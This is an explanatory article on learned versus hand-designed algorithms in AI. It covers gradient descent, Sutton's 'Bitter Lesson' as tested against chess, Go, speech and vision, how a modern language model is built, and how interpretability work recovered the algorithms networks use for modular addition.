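# Learned and hand-designed algorithms in AI research

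## What is the difference between a learned and a hand-designed algorithm?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. In artificial intelligence (AI), a hand-designed algorithm is one whose steps a person chose and wrote down, as in a route planner or a tax calculator. A learned algorithm is one encoded in numbers that an automatic training process set, as in the neural networks that transcribe speech, label photographs and write text. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. Programmers write the training process but don't choose the weights themselves.

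Both approaches are about as old as the field. *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the Turing lecture by the neural-network pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, describes two traditions. The logic-inspired tradition applied hand-designed rules of inference to hand-designed symbols, while the brain-inspired tradition adjusted the connections in simulated networks. The brain-inspired tradition now dominates. Its success has led researchers to argue about whether training finds solutions that no human designer would, whether more computing power can replace cleverer methods, and what researchers lose when they cannot explain the systems they build.

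### One task, solved twice

Suppose a program must label each rectangle "tall" or "wide", given its width and height. A programmer can write one line of code that outputs "tall" if the height is greater than the width and "wide" otherwise.

The other way starts from the formula score = a × width + b × height, where a positive score means tall and anything else means wide. This formula is a very small architecture, the fixed layout that people usually choose before training. The blanks a and b are the weights, which can start at any value, say 0.1 each. The programmer then supplies training data, which are examples with the right answers attached. The two examples here are a rectangle 1 wide and 2 high, which should score +1, and a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high, which should score −1. With the starting weights, both score 0.3, so the program classifies both as tall.

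Training needs a measure of how wrong that is. The loss is a single number that falls as the outputs approach their targets; take half the squared error, averaged over the examples. The errors are −0.7 and 1.3, which makes the loss 0.545. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. For this loss, calculus gives a simple recipe: multiply each example's error by the input that the weight multiplies, then average. The slope for a is (−0.7 × 1 + 1.3 × 2) / 2 = 0.95, and for b it is (−0.7 × 2 + 1.3 × 1) / 2 = −0.05. So a should come down a good deal and b should go up a little. Gradient descent makes exactly that change:

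θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate, a small number the programmer picks. With η = 0.2, a moves from 0.1 to −0.09 and b from 0.1 to 0.11. The tall rectangle now scores 0.13 and the wide one −0.07, both on the right side of zero, and the loss drops to about 0.41. With η = 1, the step would have overshot, so both rectangles would have been classified as wide and the loss would have risen to 0.68.

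Repeating the small step many times brings the weights to −1 and 1. The score is then height minus width, so the program has learned the programmer's rule from two examples. After only one step, it would give a rectangle 10 wide and 9 high a score of 0.09 and wrongly call it tall. Infinitely many pairs of weights classify the two training rectangles correctly but give different answers for other rectangles.

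A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Someone who chooses this bias shapes the learned algorithm without writing any of its steps. In the rectangle sorter, the bias comes from the form of the score, the starting weights, the choice of squared error and the number of steps. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 proof that a learner without an inductive bias cannot outperform memorization. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, separates hard biases from soft ones. A convolutional network, an architecture for images, has a hard bias because its designers remove most of the possible connections and force the rest to share weights, so that the same small pattern detector runs at every place in the picture. Wilson's example of a soft bias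 is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, training returns a straight line, even though the polynomial could also have produced wigglier curves. Wilson thinks soft biases are the better choice.

Large networks use the same update. A method called backpropagation calculates the slopes one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and each step uses a random sample of the data. The biggest difference is the amount of compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. One step of the rectangle sorter takes a few dozen operations.

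The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this way of programming "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay of the same title. In the older style, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In the newer one, the programmer states a goal for the program's behavior, and training searches for a program that meets it. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes Karpathy's later writing, which says that the older style automates what people can specify and the newer one automates what they can verify. This is a practical limit on the newer style, because training needs something to score.

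### What designers can hand over to training

In the rectangle task, the programmer still chose width and height as the measurements. Researchers call such measurements features, and they were among the first things designers stopped choosing by hand. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes this change in computer vision. Researchers first tried to write whole vision programs by hand, which did not work well. They then wrote only the features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and had a learning algorithm find the best way to combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and compute to let training find the features too.

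When training sets both the features and how they are combined, the whole function from input to output is learned. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe how, in an image network, the first layer of weights typically comes to respond to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and the third to parts of familiar objects, without an engineer assigning these roles.

Researchers can also hand over the design of the architecture. Clune reports that by 2019 the best published result on ImageNet, a competitive image-recognition benchmark, came from an architecture that a search algorithm had found. Researchers now use language models to do the searching. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) had sixteen agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign the component that carries information forward through a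 text. Over 80 rounds, the agents proposed changes, reviewed them, wrote the code and tested it on models with 150 million weights. Their best design also beat the baseline at 1.3 billion weights on language modeling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. The human researchers had fixed the network's depth and width, the optimizer's settings and the formula that scored each candidate.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also be learned. In the rectangle task, the rule was to multiply the gradient by 0.2 and subtract the result from the weight. Meta-learning replaces a hand-chosen rule with one found through an outer round of training, which tries many update rules, measures how well the systems they train perform, and adjusts the rule accordingly. Clune adds that an algorithm could also generate the tasks on which another system learns.

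The last item on this list is the research that produces all the others. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) tests agents that propose ideas, implement them and run the experiments, against nine efficiency goals in language modeling. It explicitly leaves out the full research process and the question of scientific novelty. People also chose the nine goals. With each handover on this list, people still decide something, but the decision moves from the steps to the layout, then to the search, and then to the score. Clune, who wants to automate as much as possible, still expects that researchers may have to supply the "materials" from which networks grow.

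### The parts of a present-day language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most leading developers keep secret how they build their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models down to the training data and logs, so a reader can sort the parts of one into learned and hand-designed.

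People chose the training objective. In the main phase of training, the loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A later phase uses reinforcement learning, which is training from rewards for a system's actions. The team picked five domains for this phase, including search and scientific reasoning, and in each one a program checked whether the model's attempt had succeeded.

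Data selection already combines learned and hand-designed parts. Three trained classifiers scored 7.75 billion web documents for quality, and fixed thresholds sorted the documents into tiers. About 10 trillion of the training tokens are synthetic, and the team chose not to check most of them, reasoning that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. To choose the proportions of its data, the team compared three mixes. In test runs with 1.5 billion weights, a mix heavy in instruction-style text scored best (an average of 40.5 over 13 benchmarks) and a web-heavy mix scored worst (36.6). Formulas fitted to 33 small models per mix predicted the reverse at 31 billion weights, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one, and the team followed the formulas. The reversal is a forecast, extrapolated to models about 20 times larger than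 any in the fit. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the developers began with 19 datasets, expanded to 57, and changed the proportions continuously throughout training.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is also partly learned and partly hand-designed. Its method, byte-pair encoding, began in 1994 as a data-compression technique, according to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026). It starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair, so the list of joins comes from counting, without gradients. The K2 team chose the method, the vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, the 25 gigabytes of text to count (about a quarter of it Arabic) and a rule that splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, call tokenizer design "largely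 artisanal" and show, in a model with 100 million weights, that training can place the boundaries once researchers have set a target of one boundary per five bytes. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports a model with learned boundaries that outperforms models with standard tokenizers, but the K2 team still used byte-pair encoding more than a year later.

The architecture is a transformer, in which each position in the text draws on earlier ones. For every position, the model multiplies its current description of the token, a list of numbers, by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much the first position draws on the second's value. People wrote that formula, but training sets the weights that determine what counts as a match. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61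 layers. Most of them contain 192 alternative blocks, called experts, and a trained router picks eight for each token. For three of the smaller models, the team copied the depth, width and attention-head counts of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

The team used AdamW as the optimizer, a hand-designed elaboration of the update above that keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and adapts the step to them. The step size followed a rule, fitted on small models, that shrinks it with the square root of the number of active weights. When the loss jumped during the run, as it once did from about 0.9 to above 9, software restarted training from a saved copy. When the jump kept recurring at the same training step, an engineer decided how far back to go.

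Training produced everything else, namely 379 billion weights, of which about 24 billion are active for any one token. The main training phase took 450,000 steps over 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. The part people write can be tiny by comparison. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) discusses a script by Karpathy that trains and runs a small language model in about 200 lines.

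The difference between learned and hand-designed algorithms is therefore one of degree. The tokenizer's joins, the quality scores, the step-size rule and the data mix all combine human choices with fitting to data. Even settings that look purely designed often came from trial and error. To choose a batch size (the amount of data per step), the K2 team trained small models at nine step sizes for each option and kept the best. They found the answer by testing rather than deriving it from theory, and such testing is a slow kind of training that involves people.

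### Who chose it, who can read it, and does compute help?

An algorithm may have been chosen by a machine, be impossible for anyone to read, or get better with more compute. It can easily have one of these properties without the others, but people arguing about learned algorithms tend to treat all three as one.

Although training chose the rectangle sorter's two weights, anyone who can subtract can understand them. Liu and colleagues' agents also found their design through a machine search, but it exists as equations and code, and its main idea is simply to add a vector to the matrix that the baseline used as memory. Conversely, people wrote every line of a large bank's software, but probably no one person can follow all of it. The weights of a large language model are harder to read than any of these because there are hundreds of billions of them, and they lack the names, comments and stated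 purposes that programmers include in code.

The cases group differently again by whether more compute helps them. It does not improve the rectangle sorter once the weights reach −1 and 1. It does help a hand-written game program that searches through possible moves, because a faster machine lets the program search further ahead. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" names search of this kind, along with learning, as the methods that benefit most from compute. Language models improve so regularly with training compute that researchers describe the improvement with formulas called scaling laws, which the K2 team relied on when it chose its data. Clune expects that algorithms which generate AI will easily make use of extra compute. He also expects that people will probably not understand the resulting machines, though either prediction could hold without the other.

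## What does the history of chess, Go, speech and vision show?

The case for methods that benefit from compute rests largely on history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern he finds in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which applies far more computation to search or learning. Sutton thinks the field still hasn't learned from this pattern.

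Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if their computers will never improve, and on a fixed computer, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the same money buys twice as much computation every two years, it buys about 1,000 times as much after 20 years. Methods that can use the extra computation improve without anyone rethinking them. Sutton grants that a researcher could pursue both approaches at once. In practice, he says, the two compete for researchers' time, and knowledge-heavy programs become too complicated to scale well.

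The essay's second claim is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Sutton says that researchers should stop writing simple accounts of space, objects, other agents or symmetries into their systems, and should build in only methods for discovering such things. This goes further than the first claim, which could be true just because computers got cheap. If the second is right, hand-designed knowledge would be too simple for the world regardless of what computers cost.

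### Chess

A chess program needs a way to look ahead and an evaluation function, which scores the positions it reaches. The standard method for looking ahead is alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will pick its best move and skips lines that cannot affect the program's choice of move. For example, if one move guarantees a level game and the program finds a reply to a second move that wins a piece, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies.

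In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue used this kind of search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 custom chips. Sutton counts the match as a win for massive search over attempts to capture how people understand chess. Deep Blue's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), also credit a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. In a reply to Sutton, the physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen points out that the evaluation used roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts studying games that earlier versions had lost. One feature, which proved critical in the second game, gave partial credit to a rook stuck behind its own pawn if that pawn might capture something. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right because its builders needed search but also used expert knowledge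 of chess.

AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, did leave most of it out. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from the rules and random weights and had the program play itself. For any position, its network gives a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v. During training, the program ran 800 simulated lines of play before each move. It favored moves that the network rated highly and moves that it had not yet tried much. The share of visits each move received, **π**, is usually a better guide than **p**, because the search has followed up the consequences. When the game ended with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), gradient descent reduced this loss:

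l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts. If the network gives v = 0.2 in a game it goes on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities toward those from the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. As the network improves, the search it guides also improves and supplies better targets for training.

AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish 8, an open-source engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish's evaluation added up hand-designed features such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, and its programmers also gave it many chess-specific rules for cutting the search short. After nine hours of training and 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that it won 155 games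 and lost six in a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a tournament. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, AlphaZero won even when Stockfish had ten times as much time.

Chess programmers measure such gaps in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

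per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points therefore means an expected score of 64%. AlphaZero's score in the longer match was about 57%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points, because most games were draws.

Hand-written chess knowledge remained competitive after AlphaZero. In January 2020, the Stockfish team released version 11, which still had no neural network, and rated it 150 Elo above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That gain was measured under different conditions from the AlphaZero match, so it doesn't show that Stockfish 11 would have won a rematch. But by then Leela Chess Zero, the best public engine of AlphaZero's kind, was no clear favorite against Stockfish. A January 2020 rating list in *CEGT* (Schüle, 2020) put Leela at 3484 on a graphics card and Stockfish 11 at 3458 on one ordinary processor. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94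 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* reports Leela's win in a 200-game final later that year. In July, Stockfish beat Leela in the TCEC final by 23 wins to 16.

Compute also contributed to this recovery. Volunteers lend their machines to Fishtest, a system that automatically plays thousands of games to decide whether to keep each change that people propose. At one point, 17,466 processor cores were playing 25,600 games a minute.

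The most direct comparison of learned and hand-written knowledge came in August 2020, when the Stockfish team added a trained network to its chess engine and could switch between the network and the hand-written evaluation within the same alpha-beta search. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test in which the network version won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a lead of 93 Elo. It examined only about half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The developers had trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions from moderately deep searches, so that one quick calculation captures some of what a slower search would find.

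The network is fast because of a hand-designed trick that came from shogi (Japanese chess) programs. In the first layer, each input represents a certain piece on a certain square, and each input that is true adds its own column of numbers to a running total. After an ordinary move, the program subtracts the column for the old square and adds the one for the new square instead of recomputing the whole total. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that this layer held 10.5 million weights and all the later layers together about 17,500, so nearly all of the weights were in the part that takes little computation to update.

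Stockfish kept the old evaluation as an option for three more years. By the time the developers deleted it in August 2023, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The developers had been tuning the rest of the engine around the network, which may partly explain why the gap had grown from 93 Elo. Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without the old evaluation.

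Stockfish is still the leading chess engine in 2026. It beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41 in the TCEC season that ended in April, its twelfth title in a row according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The current release, Stockfish 19, is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network, so Stockfish's evaluations come partly from a rival engine that it beats in matches. People also keep adding inputs to the network. Version 18 introduced inputs for threatened pieces, and version 19 introduced inputs for pairs of pawns.

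| Engine | Judging positions | Looking ahead | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | About 8,000 features, largely hand-designed | Alpha-beta search | About 200 million |
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | Hand-designed features with tuned weights | Alpha-beta search | About 60 million |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Large network, trained by self-play | Monte Carlo tree search | About 60,000 |
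| Stockfish 18 (2026) | Small network, trained on Leela's evaluations | Alpha-beta search | Over 500 million on the fastest machines |

Sutton's pattern fits the second column well, but the third column begins and ends with alpha-beta search. In 2017, Silver and colleagues questioned the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations in each branch, so a network's mistakes tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search passes the largest mistakes up to the final decision. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time. These were good arguments, but three years later Stockfish's developers made a network fast enough for alpha-beta search.

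### Go

*Learning to Play* (2026) says that Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for judging positions. Sutton recalls that early researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. By the early 2010s, the best programs had reached strong amateur level using Monte Carlo tree search guided by relatively simple patterns.

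DeepMind's AlphaGo kept that search and added deep networks, which learned first from about 30 million positions in games between people and then from self-play. Some human knowledge remained in the inputs, such as whether a move would win a "ladder", a chase across the board that ends in a capture. The 2016 paper that introduced the program, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reports that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

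In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo 100–0. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48. The AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, also compared network designs. Switching to a residual network, in which layers add corrections to a signal that passes straight through, added more than 600 Elo, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. The 100–0 score reflects both the removal of human knowledge and the better network design, so it doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

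Go also provides a small test of Sutton's claim about symmetries. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so each position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero's designers used this fact in training and search, but AlphaZero's designers didn't, because chess lacks the symmetry and they wanted one method for several games. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, and Silver and colleagues later put its winning rate at 61%. For this symmetry, learning made up for what the designers had left out. However, other details of the training had also changed, and the three-day opponent was far from the best available, since DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero for much longer.

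AlphaZero's designers kept some other knowledge. Its network had the grid structure of a board, the search used the rules to work out where each move led, and the designers scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They still gained a more general program, which learned chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings, whereas a chess engine full of pawn-structure rules is no use for Go.

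### Speech and images

In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Sutton recalls entries that used special knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. The rival approach was the hidden Markov model, which represents an utterance as a chain of hidden states, each roughly a fragment of a sound. It has one set of probabilities for which state follows which and another for the audio each state produces. Training estimates both from recordings, and the recognizer then searches for the chain that best explains new audio. Sutton says the statistical methods won, and that statistics then gradually came to dominate all of language processing.

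The competition itself was less clear-cut, because the only system to meet DARPA's targets in 1976 was a hybrid, like Deep Blue. That system, Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, understood about 95% of its test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It searched a network of states for the best path, as a hidden Markov model does, but people had written the pronunciations and the grammar in that network.

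Deep learning replaced the components of speech recognition systems one at a time. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the part that scores how well each state matches the audio. They used a deep network instead of a blend of bell curves fitted to recordings. On recorded phone calls, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, with the same 309 hours of training speech. A system of the older kind could reach 18.6%, but it needed about 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much, and several passes over each recording. The bell curves were also learned from data, so the improvement is little evidence for or against hand-written knowledge.

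Sutton lists edges, "generalized cylinders" (objects described as assemblies of tube-like parts) and SIFT among the hand-designed features that vision programs once looked for. SIFT describes the patch around a distinctive point so that a program can find it again at another size or angle. Entrants in the 2012 ImageNet contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The best system built on SIFT and similar descriptions missed the right answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 15.3% for a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

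More compute and data made that network possible. It had 60 million weights and trained on 1.2 million images for most of a week on two graphics cards. Its makers also used methods that were new or not yet standard. They chose a simpler response function for the network's units, which made training several times faster, and switched units off at random during training so that the network could not rely too heavily on any of them. The contest result reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

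Sutton says that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but these are substantial assumptions. Convolution runs one pattern detector across the whole picture, which assumes a symmetry of space, and Sutton's list of things not to build in includes both space and symmetries. Nielsen likewise objects that the best image networks typically relied on image-specific ideas. Transformers, which assume less about images, have since matched convolutional networks when they have enough training data, so on this point the later evidence supports Sutton's essay more than Nielsen's objection.

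### What could count against the essay?

Nielsen agrees that AlphaZero supports Sutton, but objects to the word "ultimately" in the claim that general methods are "ultimately the most effective". It could mean five years or a hundred, so the claim doesn't help a researcher choose a method for the next decade. Nielsen guesses, while admitting that he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything like AlphaZero in 1997. This is very plausible because AlphaZero's training used 5,000 chips to generate games, and each chip could do more operations per second than the fastest supercomputer of 1997, though at lower precision. For anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov that year, programming in expert knowledge of chess was the right decision.

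Sutton's claim is also hard to refute because it has no date. Whenever a knowledge-heavy system leads, a defender can reply that compute hasn't grown enough yet. Researchers could test the claim by giving more and more compute to two systems that differ in one piece of built-in knowledge. If the advantage from that knowledge disappears or becomes a handicap, Sutton is right about it. If the advantage holds over a thousandfold increase in compute, he is wrong about it over any range that matters to people working now.

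Computer chess offers the closest public version of this test. Stockfish beat Leela in all ten TCEC finals they played from 2020 to 2025, by between 4 and 17 games out of 100. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish scored 57.5 points in the latest one. Many things were uncontrolled, as both engines changed constantly over those years and they run on different kinds of hardware. Still, Leela, the more general design, has not caught up with Stockfish, which has chess-specific rules in its search.

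This doesn't clearly count against Sutton, however, because Stockfish uses search and learning, the two methods he recommends, on a huge scale. He treats Deep Blue's alpha-beta search as a general method, and by that standard Stockfish also consists mostly of general methods. The narrower parts that fit his argument less well include rules for skipping a line of play based on the value of captured pieces, and the inputs for threats and pawn pairs. To use Stockfish as a counterexample, a critic would have to show that these additions keep their value as computers get faster.

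The choice of cases also matters. Sutton picked four fields where computation had won, and Nielsen names others where it had not. Better algorithms, which people derived from number theory, have done far more for factoring large numbers than faster chips have, and no one trains a neural network to do a pocket calculator's job. Nielsen answers the objection that these aren't AI problems by saying that it comes close to defining AI as whatever hand-written methods are bad at. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) thinks the lesson has kept proving true, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* he also asks which problems are enough like search and learning for it to apply, which the essay doesn't answer.

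### The weak and the strong reading

People who cite "The Bitter Lesson" tend to mean one of two claims. The weak claim is that methods that depend heavily on human knowledge have tended to lose to methods that make more use of computation. The strong claim is that researchers can expect to solve the remaining problems just by scaling up an existing general method.

The four histories support the weak reading. Hand-written evaluation in chess, simple patterns in Go and SIFT in vision all lost to trained networks, by margins too large to be noise. The Stockfish comparison is the best evidence, because the search stayed the same and only the evaluation changed, from hand-written to learned. Speech is the least certain case, because Harpy mixed hand-designed and learned methods, and the later gains came from replacing one statistical method with another.

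These histories give the strong reading much less support. AlphaGo Zero beat its opponent 100–0 with a twelfth as many chips. The network for phone calls matched a system trained on six times as much data, and Stockfish gained about 90 Elo when its developers added a small network to its existing search. Even Sutton, in his account of speech recognition, writes that computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". People had to find that means, which in some cases took decades. Self-play also suits few problems. It works in chess and Go because the rules let a program generate unlimited games and score each one perfectly, whereas language models start from text that people wrote.

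Hand-designed components lasted much longer when they mostly determined how a system uses its computation, as convolution, alpha-beta search and the quick update in Stockfish's network do. Piece values, pawn-structure scores and SIFT descriptions each supplied part of the answer, and training eventually produced a better one. Four fields are too few to establish a general rule, and Stockfish's new pawn-pair inputs don't fit the pattern neatly. But the pattern is a more useful guide for someone deciding what to build in than the claim that general methods "ultimately" win.

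## What algorithms does gradient descent find?

Ratings and error rates show that trained networks beat hand-written chess knowledge and image features, but they don't show what steps the networks carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps from a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). The most complete results come from tiny networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can check an explanation against every possible input.

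### Adding on a circle

The standard test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which the total starts again from zero whenever it reaches a fixed number p. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 when p = 12. A programmer would add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 follows 5. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered all of those correctly, but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

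The algorithm they recovered turns addition into rotation. The network first places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers sit 30° apart, like the hours on a clock. The number 5 is at 150°, at the point (−0.87, 0.5), and 9 is at 270°, at (0, −1).

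The network then combines the two points. With w standing for 2πk/p, the school identities for adding angles are:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 5 and 9, they give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60°, the position of the number 2. No step computes a remainder, because 420° and 60° are the same direction.

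Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c by adding up one cosine for each frequency it uses:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. But with k = 1 alone, neighboring answers score nearly as high, and a small error could put one of them ahead. A second frequency, k = 5, places neighbors 150° apart, so their cosines are much lower.

| Candidate answer | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 5 | Total |
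|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any other | 0 or less | 0.87 or less | 0 or less |

The lead over the next-highest score grows from 0.13 to 1. The network for p = 113 used five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five, its accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others instead, its performance improved slightly. A formula using only the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

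Training found this solution partly because of a penalty on large weights. Memorizing thousands of pairs takes large, unstructured weights, while using a few circles takes much smaller ones. The circles formed gradually while the memorized answers were still in place, and accuracy jumped as the penalty removed those answers. Without such a penalty, grokking didn't occur. The penalty was a soft bias chosen by people, and it shaped the algorithm although nobody had suggested circles.

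### One algorithm or several?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and reported a different one in networks of almost the same design. They fixed the attention so that the network always weighted both inputs equally, which left it no easy way to multiply one cosine by another. The network averaged the two points instead. For 5 and 9, the average lies at 210°, midway between 150° and 270°, and halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. The paper calls this method the pizza because the averages for any one answer fall in two opposite slices of the disc.

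The pizza method fails when the two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour circle, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8, so the method can't tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart. This weakness appears in the score formula as an extra factor, |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, which is 0.5 for 5 and 9 and zero for opposite points. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network trained with p = 59, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. One circle gave the right answer for 33% of pairs, and three circles together for 91%, because some pairs with weak scores on one circle had stronger scores on another.

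That left the question of how a layer of simple units doubles an angle. Each unit, or neuron, applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that each neuron shifts the incoming angle by its own amount φ, applies ReLU to the cosine, and adds the result to the score of each candidate c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread shifts, their sum would be an integral with a known value:

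∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the circle score, up to a constant. A real network has a few hundred neurons, and each contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. In the trained weights, each neuron's outgoing shift was almost exactly twice its incoming one, as the formula requires, and the pattern held in 150 more networks. According to Yip and colleagues, the networks handle opposite points by using extra circles at twice the main frequencies, where two opposite points land in the same place. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed such circles but thought they contributed little to the final answers.

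Earlier papers had described two algorithms for modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of the same template, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem describes how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, if c is less than 91, leaves 3 when divided by 7 and leaves 10 when divided by 13, then c must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, so the networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its own circle. In the 12-hour example, the neighbors of 2 are 1 and 3 on the circle with k = 1, and 7 and 9 on the circle with k = 5, so 2 is the only answer in both groups.

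This account also explains why so few circles are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for p = 113, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by a tenth of the right answer's score. A modulus ten times as large needs eight frequencies. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at the predicted rate. With p = 66, which unlike 113 is not prime, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that gave exact groups, though they often learned only one of these alongside several approximate ones.

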